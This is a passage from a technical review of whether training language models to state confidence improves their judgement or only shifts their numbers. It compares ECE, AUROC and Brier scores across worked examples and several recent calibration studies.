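Models B and C show how training could shift stated confidence without improving judgement. Both sort their answers into the same two groups, but C assigns the groups 95% and 80% confidence, while B assigns them 90% and 30%. If training replaced C's percentages with B's, ECE would fall from 0.275 to 0 and AUROC would stay at 0.81.

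A further model, D, states 98% confidence in 50 answers and gets 49 right, and 22% confidence in the other 50 and gets 11 right. If training turns B into D, ECE is zero before and after, but AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.90. Relabelling B's confidence levels could not achieve this, because B gives the same 90% to 45 right answers and five wrong ones. To become D, B has to move four wrong answers to the lower group and four right ones to the higher group, which is an improvement in judgement.

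Accurate confidence labels can also become inaccurate when the questions get harder. Suppose B is given harder questions, on which its two groups of answers are 70% and 10% correct, but it still labels them 90% and 30%. The labels separate the two groups as well as before, but each is now 20 points too high.

| Change | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's labels become B's | 0.275 → 0 | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.276 → 0.15 |
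| B becomes D | 0 → 0 | 0.81 → 0.90 | 0.15 → 0.096 |
| B meets harder questions | 0 → 0.2 | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.15 → 0.19 |

A model's confidence is easy to shift without training the model. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of systems that classify medical images, applied standard recalibration methods in six tests. The methods cut ECE by 54% to 77% and changed AUROC by about 0.001.

### What a study has to control

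ECE alone can't show whether training improved a model's judgement or only shifted its stated confidence, so a study also needs AUROC or another measure of discrimination. Ghosh and colleagues preregistered the prediction that ECE would rank three sources of confidence in small models, but the values were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to separate, even though the sources differed widely in resolution.

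A study should also compare the trained model with a fair baseline, the untrained model after recalibration. The researcher uses a separate set of questions to find how often the untrained model is right at each confidence it states, then replaces the stated confidences with those figures. This takes little computation and doesn't change the answers. If the trained model's Brier score is no better than the baseline's, the training has achieved nothing that this substitution couldn't.

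AUROC can mislead too if training changes the answers. Suppose B starts getting every answer in its 30% group wrong and nothing else changes. It now has 45 right answers, all at 90% confidence, and 55 wrong ones, 5 at 90% and 50 at 30%. Its AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.95 because it has become worse at answering. The cleanest design therefore keeps the answers fixed and trains only the confidence. If that isn't possible, accuracy should at least stay about the same.

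Finally, the test should include new subjects of different difficulty. If a model has learned labels suited to its training questions, its confidence will not match its accuracy on these subjects, as happened with B. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, warns that confidence that barely changes with difficulty loses its calibration when the mix of cases changes.

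### Evidence for a shift

RLCR, which rewards right answers and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence, could in principle improve a model's judgement or only shift its stated confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR and two related methods. During training, calibration error (ECE) fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also fell, from just over 0.7 to between 0.64 and 0.68. The researchers conclude that the models shifted their stated confidence among a few frequently used values until its average matched their accuracy.

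The results on finished models are more mixed, but in one test training did little except shift stated confidence. On the hard problems in MinervaMath, RLCR cut ECE from 0.48 to 0.23 but raised AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.62. The trained model's confidence also responded weakly to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

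The researchers trace this to the narrow range of numbers that the model states before training. If the model produces a certain confidence value with probability π, training pushes it towards that value with strength

π · (u − J)

where u is the expected reward for that value and J is the average over all the values the model produces. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each of a set of problems, but says 95% in 99 attempts out of 100 and 40% in the other one. The squared penalty strongly favours 40%, yet the push towards it is only about 0.003. If the model said each number half the time, the push would be about 0.076, or 25 times as strong.

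*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training confidence under the same conditions and found an even purer shift in stated confidence. It occurred with a simplified form of an earlier method, in which the model states its confidence before it reasons. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this method gave an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics, almost the best of any method, but an AUROC of only 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

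The other tests reveal how it did so. The table adds GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (obscure facts).

| | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.8% | 61.4% | 62.1% | 4.9% |
| ECE | 0.023 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.756 |
| ECE if always 80.5% confident | 0.023 | 0.191 | 0.184 | 0.756 |

The last row is calculated by subtraction, and it matches the measured values almost exactly. The model seems to have learned to state about 80% confidence whatever the question, as model A does. It did so even on a test where 95% of its answers were wrong.

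### Evidence for a gain

Other results from the same two studies suggest the opposite. The table shows the averages that Wang, Luo and colleagues report for finished models on eight mathematics tests and eight tests of other subjects. Each cell gives accuracy, AUROC and ECE. CalibSFT, their own method, adds a training stage before the reinforcement learning.

| | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
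| Before training | 59.3%, 0.72, 0.34 | 45.4%, 0.66, 0.47 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 64.2%, 0.73, 0.32 | 43.9%, 0.64, 0.52 |
| RLCR | 65.3%, 0.82, 0.14 | 44.0%, 0.69, 0.31 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5%, 0.80, 0.14 | 46.4%, 0.61, 0.25 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2%, 0.86, 0.09 | 45.7%, 0.71, 0.18 |

RLCR raised AUROC here, which seems inconsistent with the training curves, possibly because training discards questions that the model gets right in all eight attempts or wrong in all eight. If the curves come from the remaining questions, they leave out the easiest comparisons. The fairest comparison for RLCR is with the row above it, because the two models have nearly the same accuracy. RLCR's AUROC is 9 points higher than that row's in mathematics and 5 points higher in other subjects, so relabelling alone can't explain the improvement.

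CalibSFT tackles the narrow range of numbers directly. The untrained model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets the confidence target

target = ½ · (share of the 50 attempts that are right) + ½ · (1 if this answer is right, 0 if it is wrong)

If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, its right answers get a target confidence of 80% and its wrong answers get 30%. These targets average 60%, so they don't teach overconfidence, but they separate good attempts from bad ones. The model gets many questions always right or always wrong, so most raw targets would be 100% or 0%. The researchers draw the same number of examples for each target value so that the model practises the whole scale. The model learns only the confidence number from wrong answers, so it doesn't imitate their faulty reasoning.

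CalibSFT alone improved both AUROC and ECE in mathematics. In other subjects, ECE fell by nearly half but AUROC dropped from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model was better calibrated, but its confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers slightly less well. Adding RLCR improved both measures. Starting from CalibSFT also improved the average AUROC and ECE of the four other reinforcement learning methods tested, though ECE got worse in 19 of the 80 individual comparisons.

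One of those 19 reverses the usual pattern. On DROP, a reading test, a model trained with a method called DCPO had an excellent ECE of 0.02 but an AUROC of only 0.59. Starting from CalibSFT raised AUROC to 0.76 but worsened ECE to 0.14.

Finlay and colleagues propose a method, also called CALIBER, that has a model state its confidence twice. They train the first confidence, stated before reasoning, to match the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed. They train the second, stated after answering, to match whether that particular answer is right. They trained two models only on mathematics, so the other subjects test whether the second confidence carries over.

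| | 7B model: ECE | 7B model: AUROC | 30B model: ECE | 30B model: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.42 → 0.09 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.03 | 0.63 → 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 0.28 → 0.08 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.30 → 0.11 | 0.60 → 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 0.72 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.89 → 0.40 | 0.58 → 0.67 |

Training only shifted the smaller model's stated confidence on GPQA, but the other five results show better judgement, with a large gain for the larger model on TriviaQA. Accuracy changed by less than 5 points in every case, so changes in the models' answers probably explain little of the improvement. Asking for confidence twice wasn't essential, since one of the methods that asks only once, after the answer, did about as well for the larger model (0.73 on GPQA and 0.87 on TriviaQA).

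A model's stated confidence can still be unreliable even if its AUROC improves. On SimpleQA, where both models were right about 5% of the time, their Brier scores were 0.16 and 0.21 (lower is better). Stating 5% confidence for every answer would have scored under 0.05.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found that training improved the confidence estimates of GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model. They asked it each training question several times, took its most common answer, and calculated how often answers with that level of agreement were right. They then trained the model to give the most common answer and state the calculated rate as its confidence. On new questions from the same three sources, ECE fell by 0.57 and AUROC rose by 0.17 on average, while accuracy changed by only about one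 point. Both measures were very poor before training. On school mathematics, for example, ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Relabelling the model's confidence levels without changing their order could have lowered ECE, but it could not have raised AUROC.

The gains were smaller in medicine, law and common misconceptions, which were not in the training data. They also didn't carry over reliably to a closely related task, in which the model is given two questions and picks the one it is more likely to get right. A model with a better general sense of its own reliability should improve at both tasks. Training on the two together gave broader gains, so the skill seems to be learnable, but the model seems to need training on each part of it.

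Most of these studies don't compare training with simply recalibrating the untrained model's confidences. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They trained a model on factual questions with a reward equivalent to RLCR's, giving 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. The untrained model had an ECE of 0.36. Temperature scaling, which makes all the confidences more or less extreme by a fitted amount, reduced this to 0.19, a version that adapts to each question reduced it to 0.17, and training reduced it to 0.04.

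This shows that training calibrated the model better than two simple recalibrations did, but not that it improved the model's judgement. A more flexible relabelling might also have brought ECE close to zero, as it does for model C. The main comparison has no AUROC. In a separate evaluation, the trained model's Brier score was 0.166, against 0.230 for a constant guess at its accuracy of 35.8%, so its confidence clearly helped separate right answers from wrong ones. It is unknown how well the untrained model's confidence already did this. The answers also changed, and the share that exactly matched the key rose from 24.5% to 27.4% in the main comparison.

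### What does trained confidence follow?

A gain in AUROC does not show what the model has learned to detect. Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The prediction comes from a probe, a small added component that computes a number from the model's internal state before the model answers, so the results apply to trained confidence but not to confidence expressed in words. The trained copy only predicts the accuracy of the original model's answers, so training does not change those answers.

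They compared the predictions with two quantities. One is the probability that the original model gives to the right option. The other is its consistency, defined as

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over them. If a model puts 90% on one of four options and splits the rest equally, its consistency is 0.69. That figure is the same whether the favoured option is right, which makes the accuracy 90%, or wrong, which makes it about 3%.

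The trained predictions tracked accuracy on questions similar to the training data and consistency on questions further away. When one model was trained on arithmetic and tested on other types of arithmetic, its predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When the same model was trained on medical questions and tested on new medical topics, its predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on medical and academic questions. The correlation with consistency also appeared earlier in training than the correlation with accuracy.

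Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn two separate things. They learn how well they do on particular topics, which an outside observer could also learn from the models' results. They also learn to judge how settled their own answer is, which they can do for any question. Only this second ability transfers well to new topics, but it can miss consistent errors. The models predicted a high chance of being correct on many questions where the original model reliably chose a wrong option. A model that always wrongly dates the Suez Canal to 1867 would probably stay confident in that date unless the training covered similar questions.

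This is still a gain of a kind, since a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on new medical topics is useful. The size of the gain is hard to judge. The average correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.73, but the first figure comes from asking the untrained models for a number and the second comes from the probe. The difference therefore combines the effect of training with the effect of changing the method.

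#### Hard questions or wrong answers?

AUROC can also rise because a model gets better at recognising hard questions, even if it can't tell a good answer to a question from a bad one. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested for this in models that answer questions about images. They compared Qwen3-VL-4B with a version that other researchers had trained for calibration, and replaced parts of each model's response before asking the model for its confidence.

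Swapping the final answer for a different one barely changed the untrained model's confidence in 58% to 72% of cases, depending on the test, compared with 78% to 89% for the trained model. The difference was larger for swapped image descriptions, where confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases before training and 82% to 90% after. The trained model also wrote doubts such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in 57% of its responses, compared with 23% for the untrained model, but its confidence didn't systematically fall after them.

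The size of the increase is uncertain because the two models needed somewhat different procedures, since only the trained one writes its response in labelled parts. The finding still matters for anyone reading a single answer, because confidence that depends mainly on the question is little help in judging whether that answer is right. Comparing the model's confidence in right and wrong attempts at the same question would reveal this problem, whereas an ordinary AUROC mixes the ability to judge how hard a question is with the ability to judge a particular answer.

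### Was the information already there?

Training might also teach a model to report information it already represents internally. Its stated confidence would become more informative, but the model would have no new ability to detect its errors.

There is good evidence that stated confidence leaves out information available inside the model. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared stated confidence with an internal measure in a small model, using images that the model classified with 99% accuracy. The two measures look alike on a reliability diagram because both are high nearly all the time, but stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 and the internal measure had one of 0.92. Both figures are rough because the model made so few errors.

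Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, located information about accuracy and about stated confidence inside three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict, from a model's internal activity, how often the model would solve a problem in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions correlated with the actual rate at 0.80. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity, with a similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 1 means identical. Similar patterns would be expected if the model based its stated confidence on the information used by the first probe.

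They then connected the two without retraining the model. For each problem, the first probe supplied a target, and they added a pattern to the model's activity that moved its stated confidence towards that target. The model solved the problems in a separate run, so this couldn't affect its answers. On a set of mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral 7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B.

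Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the knowledge and fail to express it, which goes slightly beyond their results. They report no AUROC, and because the models were overconfident, lower confidence on every answer would explain some of the improvement. The probe was also trained on the models' marked answers, so it may pick up patterns that the model never uses as a sign of doubt.

Guo, Gu and colleagues measured internal changes that fit the same account. Training changed the probabilities of the confidence digits but little else in the response, and the model's internal representations kept almost the same structure. Before training, the model gave high confidence numbers to both right and wrong answers, but afterwards it gave low numbers to many of the wrong ones. The researchers think training sharpened a weak signal that was already present.

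#### A negative result and a second attempt

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested this idea on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and registered the plan and success criteria in advance. Before training, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 on trivia questions, while a probe of its internal state reached 0.81. Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 questions ten times each, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right.

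The registered experiment failed, with AUROC falling to 0.51 and accuracy dropping from 57.2% to 49.6%. Cacioli blames a filter in the plan, which kept only questions whose most common answer was right. The filter was meant to stop the model from learning wrong answers, but it also removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. Almost every remaining example had a stated confidence of 95%, so the model learned to give that figure.

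Without the filter, AUROC rose to 0.77. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.50, so the improvement didn't come from practising the format. The trained model almost always gave a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated 5% and 77% of those it rated 95%, which makes its ECE about 0.18. Training therefore made the model much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its stated confidence was badly off. Replacing the two ratings with 22% and 77% would fix most of the remaining calibration error.

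The second attempt wasn't registered, used one model and one training run, and lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from answers that were easier to classify. Cacioli suggests training the model to repeat its original answer word for word and add only a confidence level, which would show whether this was the case.

### When a shift is enough

Training that only shifts a model's stated confidence can still help users a great deal, because most of them can't correct that confidence themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot one question about a drug has no record of how often its past answers with "80%" confidence were correct.

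The reader in the earlier example loses 1 point for a wrong answer and 0.3 for having no answer, so they accept any answer with more than a 70% chance of being correct. The table shows what happens if this reader trusts each model's stated confidence.

| | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 50 | 5 | 0.20 |
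| Model D | 50 | 1 | 0.16 |

Changing C's labels to B's halves the loss, while the real improvement from B to D reduces it by only another 0.04. Even model A, which can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, does better than C, because its stated 60% is accurate and low enough that this reader looks elsewhere. The benefit of relabelling depends on the reader's threshold. At 85%, C's original labels would already lead to the same choices as B's.

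Stated confidence also matters for software that acts on it. Guo, Gu and colleagues built a system that searches for evidence when the model's confidence is low. With the untrained model, it searched on 13% of questions and got 22% of answers exactly right. With the trained model, it searched on 48% and got 42% right. The trained model was also slightly better without searching, so the change in stated confidence doesn't explain all of the difference.

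If a developer only needs to shift a model's stated confidence, training may be the wrong method. Relabelling the numbers afterwards takes almost no work and can't damage the answers. Hedges in running text are less convenient to relabel because a person or program has to rewrite them, and the labels need checking again whenever the questions get harder. Expressing confidence in words also limits how much improvement in judgement can be measured. When Wang, Luo and colleagues had RLCR models choose among "low", "medium" and "high", AUROC in mathematics was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for percentages, because three labels produce many more ties.

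### Long answers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a single answer to grade. Miao and Ungar leave open-ended text to future work, as do Yax and colleagues. A probe that predicts whether a model will solve a problem has no obvious equivalent for a biography with 30 claims.

The experiments on long answers provide only suggestive evidence. In the UNCLE experiments, training made Llama 3 8B's hedges more informative but also changed its answers. Band and colleagues do not report AUROC in their main results.

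LOVEC comes closest to a proper test of whether training improves judgement, because its trained models can rate a fixed text sentence by sentence. An untrained model could rate the same sentences, and its recalibrated ratings would be the missing baseline. The comparison would also need an AUROC calculated within each text, because otherwise a model could improve its score just by giving low confidence to every sentence about obscure people.
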